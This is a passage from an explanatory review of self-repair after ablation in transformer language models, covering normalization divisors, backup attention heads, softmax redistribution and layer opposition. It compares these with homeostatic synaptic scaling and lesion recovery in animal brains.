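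The earlier normalizations have less predictable effects. They rescale the input to attention and MLP layers, whose outputs don't change in proportion to it. A larger input can change how strongly a head concentrates on one word, or which MLP neurons become active. Ablating a component changes the divisors in these normalizations, which can affect almost every later part of the model, so the limit on restoring information applies only to the final normalization.

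### When ablation shrinks the divisor

Removing a head doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. If h is the stream and v is the head's output, the new length follows from this equation:

new length² = old length² − 2(h · v) + length of v²

The dot product h · v is large when the head's output points in the same direction as the stream. In the example, it is 18, so the squared length falls from 100 to 73. A head whose output points against the rest of the stream has a negative dot product, and removing the head makes the stream longer.

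Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream usually gets shorter because components tend to agree. When one head strongly predicts the correct token, others probably do as well. They tested this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

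Even a small change in the divisor can matter. If one token leads another by 10 logits, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the lead. For comparison, a head's direct effect often counts as large once it exceeds 1, and it rarely reaches 4.

Zero-ablating a head can even raise the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this for another last-layer head, in Pythia-160M, on tokens where the head had a positive direct effect. As in Pythia-1B, only the final normalization comes after such a head, so only normalization could have caused the increase.

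This can happen if the stream again has 6 units towards the answer and 8 elsewhere, but the head supplies 1 of the 6 and 5 of the 8. Removing the head leaves 5 units towards the answer and 3 elsewhere, with a length of 5.83. The normalized answer signal rises from 0.60 to 0.86, even though the head had been contributing 0.10 to it, because most of the head's output was unrelated to the answer and had been increasing the divisor.

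Zero ablation doesn't always change the divisor more than other kinds of ablation do. For one head in GPT-2-small, all three kinds changed it by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda still recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor during the test.

### Why the estimates differ

Three studies have estimated how much normalization contributes, but their percentages have different denominators.

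| Study | Damage | Quantity measured | Share due to normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, resample ablation | The head's direct effect | Around 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons pushed towards their values for the opposite answer | The change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | Three heads, zero ablation | The growth in backup heads' importance | About 20% |

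The 30% figure is a rough average across many layers and models. Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to normalization by the head's direct effect on each token, using the tokens where that effect was largest. Some of the results were extreme, so they counted anything above 100% as 100% and anything below zero as zero. For example, if normalization adds 0.2 logits and the head's direct effect was 0.1, the share is 200%, which they would count as 100%.

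The 30% average could mean that normalization restores 30% on every token, or that it restores everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the second reading may be closer to the truth, and call the figure directional rather than precise. The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although they describe it in places as a share of self-repair. If the whole model restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalization supplied 30 percentage points of that, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

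Ahmad and colleagues asked whether normalization could explain a reversal in some neurons' effects. When their models judged whether statements were true or false, these neurons normally worked against the correct verdict, but they supported it when the researchers disturbed one or two important earlier neurons. One such neuron's contribution in Gemma changed from −1.42 on true statements to +1.22. Normalization's divisor can't cause this reversal, because dividing a negative number by a positive one always gives a negative number.

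They also calculated how much of each change the divisor could explain, for one neuron in each of three models. The highest share was 4.5%, for the neuron in Qwen, whose contribution on true statements rose by 6.94 from −2.86. The final normalization multiplied signals by 0.89, which alone would have raised the contribution by 0.31. This case involved a very strong disturbance, which moved the earlier neurons four times as far as the difference between their values for true and false statements. When the disturbance stayed within the normal range, the highest share was 0.6%. In six of the twelve cases, the divisor would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction.

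This result does not contradict the estimate of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues pushed the earlier neurons towards their values for the opposite answer, and beyond, instead of deleting them. In the first worked example, suppose a researcher replaces the head's output of 3 with −3. The stream then has 0 units towards the answer and 8 elsewhere, so its length falls from 10 to 8. Replacing the output with −9 brings the length back to 10, and −15 raises it to 14.4. A strong enough push therefore makes the divisor larger. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion tends to make the divisor smaller, and advise freezing it in experiments that delete components.

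Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2-small while freezing every LayerNorm's divisors at their values from the intact run. They measured how much each remaining head's importance grew after the ablation. With the divisors frozen, the eight known backup heads kept 81% of their growth, which fell from 0.076 to 0.062 on the paper's scale. The other heads' average growth fell from about zero to −0.030.

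When the normalization divisors were frozen, the chance that a randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen other head rose from 94% to 98%. Normalization had therefore been raising the scores of heads in general, which made the backups harder to pick out. Most of the backups' growth must come from something other than rescaling, such as their stronger attention to the right name.

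None of these three percentages measures normalization's share of all self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* comes closer. Of the 0.97 logits that GPT-2 XL restored, weaker copy suppression and the other components supplied 0.83, which leaves about 0.14, or a seventh, for the final normalization. The share will vary from case to case, and it reaches 100% when only the final normalization comes after the ablated head.

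### The same effect as an error in attribution

A changing divisor also complicates measuring direct effects. The usual method, direct logit attribution, uses the divisor from the undamaged run. A researcher could instead subtract the component's output from the final stream, recalculate the divisor, and measure how much the logit changes. Baroni and colleagues reserve the term "direct effect" for this second measurement.

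In the example where removing a head raised the answer signal, direct logit attribution gives the head a value of +0.10. The second method gives 0.60 − 0.86 = −0.26, because the answer signal is lower when the head is present. The two values have opposite signs, so they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head helps.

Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods for every attention head in GPT-2-small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The gap between the methods averaged 49% of the effect measured by the second method (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without LayerNorm, the gap was 0%. A control model that had the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm had a gap of 58%, so the training itself didn't remove the gap.

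The 0% result follows from the mathematics, because the two methods are the same calculation when the divisor is fixed. The 49% is more informative. When a researcher removes a head's output from the final stream, the gap between the methods is exactly the self-repair due to normalization. Baroni and colleagues treat this gap as an error in attribution, while Rushing and Nanda treat it as compensation.

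Even so, normalization doesn't restore 49% of the loss. Baroni and colleagues measured the size of each gap but not its direction, so their average includes cases where the divisor increased the damage. They also included every token, while Rushing and Nanda's figure covers only the tokens where a head mattered most.

Removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output. A gradient measures how much the model's output changes when an internal value changes slightly. The result contradicted expectations in earlier research and suggests that other nonlinear steps, including one inside the attention heads, cause much of the error.

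### Redistribution inside an attention head

An attention head gives each position in the text a score. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of a position = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all positions

Softmax is a kind of divisive normalization. It makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one position's score raises the weights of all the others. The head's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors, which hold the information it can copy from each position.

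Edin and colleagues call the resulting compensation attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Ablating the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Testing one score at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, but ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

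The effect is nearly as strong when the third position has a little weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the output is 0.90. Removing either of the first two positions lowers it to 0.82, a loss of 0.08. Removing both lowers it to 0, a loss of 0.90, which is more than five times the sum of the separate losses.

Gradients miss the importance of these scores as well. Edin and colleagues derive this formula for position j:

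gradient for score j = s(j) × sum over other positions k of s(k) × [g(j) − g(k)]

Here s is a position's weight, and g measures how much the model's output changes when that weight changes. If the other positions with substantial weight have the same g as position j, their terms are zero, and only positions with very small weights contribute. In the example with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the gradient for the first weight is 1, but the gradient for its score is only 0.45 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.045. Raising the score would increase the first weight mostly by reducing the second, which carries the same information.

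Edin and colleagues report that attention self-repair occurred on all inputs and in all the language models they tested. To correct for it, they flattened the softmax weights when calculating gradients. This gives positions with different information more influence on the result and approximates the effect of disturbing several scores at once. They combined this with a frozen LayerNorm divisor and a third correction. The full method had the best results on the circuit-localization part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that find the components behind a behaviour.

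When an attention head loses access to one position, softmax redistributes that position's weight to the others. Unlike the final normalization, this can preserve information, as long as the text or the earlier layers have put a copy at another position. If "Mary" appears at two positions, a head that loses access to one can copy the name from the other. It will copy more of "John" instead if that is what the second position holds.

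This kind of compensation matters most when a researcher ablates an earlier component that influences a head's scores. It can't offset ablation of the head itself, because that replaces the head's whole output, whichever position it came from. The standard measure of self-repair relies on direct effects, so it mostly misses this compensation.

### Cortical and transformer normalization compared

| Feature | Visual cortex | LayerNorm and RMSNorm |
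|---|---|---|
| What contributes to the divisor | A pool of neurons, with unequal influence | Every number in the vector at one position, with equal influence |
| Delay | Takes effect after an initial burst of firing | Applies fully before the next step of the calculation |
| Variation | Differs between neurons and between cortical layers | Same rule throughout the model |
| Possible change | Depends on connections that can change with experience | Fixed division, followed by learned values that stay frozen in testing |

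Both kinds of normalization depend on the current input, so they can respond immediately to damage that the network has never encountered. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, which presents a model of human selective listening, uses layer normalization because sensory systems also scale their responses by a function of the current stimulus.

Brains and transformers differ in which signals share a divisor. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to recordings from macaques looking at natural images to learn which features normalized one another. Within the receptive field, features mainly normalized others with similar orientations, whereas textbooks describe a pool that includes all orientations equally. In such a circuit, losing neurons that prefer vertical edges should most increase the responses of neurons with similar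 preferences, which are the ones best placed to replace the missing signal. A transformer's divisor amplifies everything at a position equally, whether or not it is related to the missing signal.

We can tell from the experiment which features belong to the pool, but not whether animals learn this arrangement. The researchers' model learned it from recordings. In the brain, the pool could result from development, experience or both. Damage could also change it later, if the relevant synapses are plastic.

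Even with a uniform pool, the constant in the cortical equation makes cortical normalization behave differently from a transformer's. If the constant were zero, the two would be almost equivalent, and drives of 6 and 8 would give the first neuron a response of 0.36, the square of the 0.60 in the transformer example. LayerNorm and RMSNorm also include a constant, but it is almost always too small to matter. A stream with 0.6 units towards the answer and 0.8 elsewhere has the same normalized signals as one with 6 and 8. In the cortical example, the same tenfold reduction lowers the first neuron's response from 0.29 to 0.014. Cortical normalization can therefore make up for a general loss of drive only while the remaining drive is large compared with the constant, but a transformer's final normalization can restore almost any loss of size.

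## Are backup components switched on, or were they opposing all along?

When a researcher ablates part of a model and a later component makes up for some of the loss, the compensation can be described in two ways. In the recruitment account, the later component was a dormant backup until the ablation brought it into use. In the standing-response account, the component was already responding to the earlier part's signal, in proportion to the signal's strength, and the ablation only changed that signal. Both accounts are compatible with frozen weights, but they differ on how the component's output should change as the signal weakens.

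### Ablating each head twice

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups. The researcher first chooses a primary set, the components whose backups they want to find. The method then measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice:

score = size of effect with the primary set removed − size of effect with the primary set present

Ablating a head changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The size of the effect is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the undamaged model. If an ablation raised all the logits equally, the effect size would be zero, because the probabilities would stay the same. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so it also works on tasks where nobody knows which logit to watch.

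Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example is a contribution w to the logits that can arrive by two routes:

contribution = [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed, and b is the backup's activation, which is normally 1 and is 0 if a researcher ablates it. When q is 1, the backup's term is multiplied by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient is zero. The backup therefore looks just like a component unrelated to the task. When q is 0, the whole contribution depends on the backup.

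In GPT-2-small, the primary set was the three name movers, and conditional co-ablation ranked the other 141 heads. Gong and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone gave 0.758, because this also favours heads that matter whether or not the name movers are working. Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect in the intact and damaged models. Still, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty were known backups.

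The result also depends on which heads the researcher removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these trios as the primary set, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the backups don't simply respond to any damage of that size. Removing just one of the three name movers was enough to reach an AUC of 0.94.

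Real backups are not perfectly dormant, and the intact model contains clues to which heads they are. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking reached an AUC of 0.93. The result is consistent with their proof, which covers only measurements of one component at a time, but it means that these particular backups can be found without damaging the model.

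Gong and colleagues also applied their freezing test to the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. With the name movers removed, freezing these heads lowered the margin for the right name by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation, and freezing the eight with the largest effects in the damaged model lowered it by only 0.03. So the heads' response preserves part of the margin. But a larger drop doesn't mean a better list of backups. Freezing the eight heads that varied most closely with the name movers lowered the margin by 1.97, and only three of those heads were known backups.

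Freezing can't show whether the ablation switched on a useful response or the response was there all along, because blocking it makes the answer worse in either case.

The method's advantage is less clear in models other than GPT-2-small, because nobody has a list of their known backups to compare with. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, then removed ten more. Removing the ten with the highest conditional scores did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, by an average factor of 6.7 when each model family counted equally. But removing the ten chosen by the best gradient method, which used only the intact model, did more damage than removing random heads by an average factor of 6.9.

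### Changing the signal in steps

Removing a component completely gives only two points to compare, before and after, which is too few to tell a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They then set the core's activation to a chosen dose, λ:

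activation = midpoint + λ × (normal activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two partner statements. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 3, which carries no information about the verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, the value for the false statement.

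Ordinary ablations also have a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. In this example, zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement, where the normal activation is 1, the same ablation gives a dose of +1.5 and strengthens the signal. Mean ablation tends to give a dose closer to 0, but not reliably. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the dose from mean ablation for two of GPT-2-small's name movers, the median was about 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the normal range of −1 to 1 on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

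At each dose, they measured how much various later units, mostly single MLP neurons, contributed to the right verdict. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core received a matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution, E, supports the right verdict, and a negative one opposes it. Within the normal range, E roughly followed a straight line:

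E = own + slope × λ

The first term, "own", is what the unit contributes at a dose of 0, when the core provides no information about the verdict. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it supports the verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger, and a relay if its slope is positive.

One neuron in Llama-3-8B had an own term of −0.015 and a slope of −0.032, so its contribution is −0.047 at the normal dose, −0.015 when the signal is absent, and +0.017 when the signal is reversed. The neuron goes from opposing the right verdict to supporting it while following the same linear rule. These contributions are tiny compared with the model's margin, but the steepest counterweight in Qwen had a slope about 36 times as large.

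Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at doses of ½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range. This is good evidence for a gradual response but weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lay between the fitted ones, where most smooth curves would fit well. A slightly curved line fit the new doses better.

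The weights alone partly predict how strongly a unit will respond. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions each later unit reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.73 across all units, and between 0.55 and 0.82 within each model. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of the slope, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It predicted the size of a unit's contribution in the undamaged model about as well as the size of its slope.

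These results come from one true/false task, read at a single answer position. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the model. Most responses level off at doses beyond −1, where the straight line no longer applies, and many units change sign only at those doses. Among the units whose crossing point could be located, 21 changed sign within the normal range and 32 beyond it.

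### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Parts of an intact model can oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs were equally long, the later one would cancel about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

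The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each model's layers, and it developed during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had appeared in the middle layers by 21%.

To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before it reached the later layer. The cosine similarity fell almost linearly as the factor increased. At a factor of 0, which removes the earlier output, the similarity was sometimes positive, mostly in the early layers, meaning that the later layer added some of what was missing. Like the neuron in Llama, a layer with fixed weights can go from opposing a signal to supplying it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing the output puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the compensation might have a separate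 cause.

They also found that the later layer almost completely reversed some directions in the earlier layer's output and strengthened others. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the ones that don't fit. For example, at the digits "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones.

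Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested whether the later layer opposes the earlier layer's output because it rejects unsuitable content, and found little support. They measured damping, which is how much less a layer writes along a direction because that direction is already present in its input. If the later layer rejects unsuitable content, it should damp the earlier layer's real output much more than a random vector of the same length. But in the six models with the clearest opposition, 55% to 70% of the opposition would remain if the later layer damped the real output only as much as a random vector. In three models with weaker opposition, 40% to 50% would remain.

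Most of the rest did not depend on the content either. In the six clearest cases, the later layer damped random vectors from the typical range of the earlier layer's outputs almost exactly as much as the real output. In seven models, the MLP damped the parts of the earlier output that made the model's predictions worse at nearly the same rate as the parts that made them better, so it did not selectively damp harmful content.

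Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace most of the damping to gated neurons. In most recent language models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a gate function, and multiplies the result by the other. A closed gate would ideally output zero, but the usual functions, SiLU and GELU, output slightly negative values. If the gate outputs −0.2 and the ungated sum is 3, the neuron's activation is −0.6. If the neuron's output weights also point in the same direction as the weights for the ungated sum, the neuron subtracts a little of the signal in that direction. Across ten gated models, closed neurons of this kind supplied 71% to 140% of the damping. The share can exceed 100% because other neurons amplify the signal.

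When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative gate values to zero in one MLP at a time, most or all of the opposition disappeared. The cosine similarity rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures exclude each layer's average output and a few unusually large dimensions of the stream.

This damping could produce self-repair without any backup. In the unmodified versions of these two models, the next MLP wrote less along the direction of the earlier layer's output when that output was present. The reductions were 34% and 50% of the output's length. Removing the output would therefore make the MLP write that much more along that direction, whether or not the output had been useful. These measurements are of the residual stream, so they don't show how much of a lost logit the effect would restore.

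Opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation for backups, because GPT-2 lacks it and yet has the best-documented backup heads. GPT-2's MLPs have no gated neurons, but they still damp earlier signals through active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. Two layers oppose each other overall only if this damping outweighs everything else the later layer writes along the same direction.

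### How far the two accounts conflict

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. In Gong and colleagues' example, the perfectly dormant backup contributes (1 − q) × w. If q could take values between 0 and 1, this contribution would rise linearly from zero to w as the primary signal weakened. In the dose study's terms, the dormant backup is a counterweight whose own contribution and slope happen to cancel at the normal dose.

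The table below compares four invented units, each with a slope of −1. The last column uses a simplified co-ablation score, in which the size of a unit's effect is the square of its contribution.

| Unit | Own | Normal signal (λ = 1) | Signal absent (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) | Co-ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Partly active backup | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
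| Weak opponent of the answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Strong opponent of the answer | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

Removing the signal raises every unit's contribution by 1, so all four make up the same amount of the loss. But the co-ablation score ranks them very differently, because it favors effects that grow in magnitude, and an opponent's effect shrinks when it stops opposing. The method can therefore find backup heads but will tend to miss anti-erasure. The dose study includes both kinds of unit, though most of its counterweights opposed the right verdict from the start. Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the teams studied different components.

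"Opposing" also has two meanings here. A unit can oppose the right answer, which gives it a negative contribution, or oppose the earlier component's signal, which gives it a negative slope. A unit with a negative slope may still support the right answer at every dose, like the partly active backup in the table. The known backups in GPT-2-small are of this second kind, at least when taken together. They already supported the right name before the ablation, but the name movers suppressed that support, much as inhibition holds back a latent input in the cortex.

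Both teams tested these heads, and their results suggest that the heads were responding all along rather than being switched on by damage. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of the name movers, using pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Of the seven known backups they could test, five had reliably negative slopes. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest.

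Gong and colleagues reduced the output of all three name movers in steps of a quarter. At each step, they measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups' importance starts above zero and increases by nearly the same amount each time. These figures give no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

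The evidence for individual heads is less consistent. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the direct contribution of head 6 in layer 10 tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head, possibly because they changed only two of the name movers and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct effect. Their results also depended on how they chose the replacement values. When they used a different rule to choose these values, all ten heads they tested had reliable slopes.

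A chain of simple responses can also look like something more complicated. The response of the second negative name mover, in layer 11, first fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that this head was mainly responding to the copy-suppression head in layer 10, which was itself responding to the name movers. When they controlled the copy-suppression head's dose along with the name movers', the curve became almost straight, and its slope nearly quadrupled.

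Neither team's results rule out switches on individual prompts, because both sets of figures are averages. A backup could switch on abruptly at a different point on each prompt, for example after the loss of 20% of the signal on one, 50% on another and 80% on a third. The average over many such prompts would still rise smoothly.

An experiment that could separate the accounts would therefore follow one backup head on one prompt at a time. It would first raise and lower the name movers' output slightly around its normal value and measure the head's response, which gives a slope for the undamaged model. It would then reduce the name movers' signal to zero in small steps, holding other responding heads fixed so that a chain of responses couldn't be mistaken for a switch. If the standing-response account is right, that slope should roughly predict the head's contribution all the way down. If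 the ablation recruits the head, small changes should have little effect, and the contribution should then jump well above the prediction. A gentle curve would not count as recruitment, because attention weights don't change in exact proportion to their input.

A variation on the freezing test could then measure how much any jump matters. After removing the name movers, the researcher would freeze the backup at the output its slope predicts instead of its normal output. Any further fall in the margin would be the part of the repair that a proportional response can't explain.

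## What do hours, days and retraining add to recovery?

Homeostatic plasticity can return deprived neurons to roughly their old level of activity within days, even without practice. Training can also rebuild a lost skill. Neither happens in a frozen transformer, which can recover in a comparable way only if somebody retrains it after the damage.

### How a neuron returns to its usual firing rate

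Synaptic scaling strengthens or weakens a neuron's excitatory synapses together. Researchers first described it in 1998, in cortical neurons growing in a dish. They measured the current that a single packet of the transmitter glutamate produces in the receiving cell. When they blocked all activity for a long time, this current grew. When they blocked inhibition instead, the neurons at first fired faster, but over 48 hours the current shrank and firing returned to nearly its original rate.

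Turrigiano (2008), in *The Self-Tuning Neuron*, explains scaling as a response to the neuron's own firing:

1. The neuron fires less, so less calcium enters the cell.
2. Sensors that depend on calcium register the change, and more glutamate receptors accumulate at the synapses.
3. The same input now produces a larger current, so the neuron fires more.

The adjustment stops when firing is back near its usual level. It doesn't depend on how well the animal is performing, so it can proceed without practice.

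If scaling multiplies the strength of every synapse by the same factor, it preserves the relative strengths set by learning. Suppose three synapses have strengths of 2, 4 and 10. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 3, 6 and 15, so the strongest is still five times as strong as the weakest. Adding 3 to each would give 5, 7 and 13, so the strongest would be only 2.6 times as strong as the weakest, and the neuron would discriminate less between its inputs.

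In practice, synaptic scaling often doesn't multiply every current by the same factor. *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity* describes a test that ranks the currents in silenced and normal cultures by size, then divides each current from the silenced cultures by the current of the same rank from the normal ones. A single factor would give the same ratio at every rank, but the ratio rose across at least three quarters of the range, so the larger currents had grown proportionally more. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that blocking activity in living animals also enlarged several kinds of synaptic current, none of them by a uniform factor. Scaling may therefore preserve the relative strengths of synapses only approximately.

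It is also unclear what a neuron senses when it scales its synapses. *Upward synaptic scaling is dependent on neurotransmission rather than spiking* compared two drugs, each applied to cultures for 24 hours. One stopped all firing, while the other blocked glutamate receptors and reduced firing only moderately. If scaling depended on the firing rate, the first drug should have caused more of it, but synaptic currents rose to 147% of normal with the first drug and 143% with the second. The loss of incoming transmission therefore seems to have mattered more than the loss of firing. Inhibitory synapses may follow a different rule, since the work on GABAergic scaling found that changes in firing triggered it.

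Neurons can also adjust their excitability, which is called intrinsic plasticity. Desai, Rutherford and Turrigiano (1999), in *Plasticity in the intrinsic excitability of cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that blocking activity in cultures for two days made the main excitatory cells of the cortex more excitable and altered the sodium and potassium currents that determine how readily a neuron fires. If a neuron needs 10 units of excitation to fire and now receives only 8, it could strengthen its synapses by a quarter or lower its threshold to 8. Lowering the threshold would leave the relative strengths of its synapses unchanged.

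Scaling and intrinsic plasticity restore a neuron's activity but not the information it has lost. Suppose a neuron receives 6 units of excitation from the hand and 4 from the face. If it loses the hand input, multiplying the face input by 2.5 brings the total back to 10, but all of it now comes from the face. A transformer's final normalization has the same limitation, because it enlarges the remaining signals without replacing the missing one.

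### Recovery in living animals

Silencing a whole culture for a day or more is an extreme intervention, and *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* questions whether scaling occurs under normal conditions. But large losses of activity do occur after an injury. *Synaptic scaling and homeostatic plasticity in the mouse visual cortex in vivo* (Keck, Keller and colleagues, 2013) studied mice with destroyed retinas. According to *When neurons have less to say, they say it with particular emphasis*, a Max Planck Society press release on the study, activity in the visual cortex fell only to half its original level because the area also receives signals from other parts of the brain. Synapses began to enlarge within hours, and activity returned to its original level after 24 to 48 hours.

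The mice were still blind even after the activity recovered. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* also notes that Keck and colleagues did not think scaling could account for the whole recovery.

Keith Hengen and colleagues found a slower recovery in young rats after closing one eye. Firing in the part of the visual cortex that depends on that eye fell over the first two days, then returned to baseline over the next two or three, although the eye was still closed. Synaptic currents, measured in slices of tissue, also fell and then rose. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* reviews later recordings in which individual neurons returned to their own earlier firing rates. This is a stricter form of recovery than a return of the average rate, which could also happen if some neurons became overactive while others stayed quiet.

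In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) followed individual neurons in adult mice after removing an eye. Only a fraction of the excitatory neurons recovered their activity, and the inhibitory neurons did not recover at all. The excitatory neurons that recovered had tended to be active together before the eye was removed. These mice and Hengen's rats differed in species, age, type of damage and recording method, so it is hard to say why recovery was more complete in the rats.

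These experiments show scaling and recovery happening together, but not that one causes the other. *Homeostatic plasticity and synaptic scaling in the adult mouse auditory cortex* comes closer to a causal test. It reports that partial hearing loss weakened the cortex's responses to sound, and that responses to louder sounds recovered within three days. By then, the current from a single packet of transmitter had grown 21%, from 5.45 to 6.62 picoamperes, in 13 cells from three mice compared with 13 from three controls. The responses did not recover in mice that lacked a signalling molecule needed for scaling. The missing molecule has other functions too, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that scaling produced the recovery.

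### Why the timing of a test matters

Homeostatic recovery can mislead researchers who use lesions to find out what a brain area does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this in zebra finches, songbirds whose males learn a courtship song and repeat it with little variation. A brain area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitatory input from a smaller area called Nif.

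When Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs broke down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird just beginning to learn. Injecting the same dose outside Nif but closer to HVC had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. The researchers also destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. These birds did not sing on the first day, and when they started again on the second, their songs were much the same as before. Taken alone, this second result would suggest that the song does not depend on Nif.

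The researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side and through the recovery. In the four birds they analysed, which had lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 63% of the loss was made up in that time. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during the song differed from its earlier pattern by no more than recordings normally drift over a few days.

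These birds sang while they were recovering, so the recordings alone can't rule out practice as the cause. The birds with damage on both sides provide better evidence against this, because they did not sing until their songs had recovered. In the recorded birds, the timing of HVC's activity also recovered mainly overnight, when they were not singing, while its overall strength recovered mainly during the day.

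The same discrepancy appeared in rats. Otchy and colleagues trained them to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Injecting muscimol into motor cortex severely disrupted this skill, even though the drug reached a much smaller area than the lesions covered. In one rat, the researchers first disrupted the skill with the lowest dose of muscimol and later destroyed the motor cortex. Ten days after the lesion, with no training in between, the rat performed as it had before.

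Otchy and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing instructive areas, which supply information that the behaviour needs, from permissive areas, which only have to be active so that other areas can do their work. Nif appears to be permissive for an adult's song, because HVC holds the pattern but normally needs Nif's excitation to produce it. Someone who tested the birds within an hour of silencing Nif might wrongly conclude that it stores part of the song, while someone who tested them a week after a lesion might wrongly conclude that it has no influence on singing.

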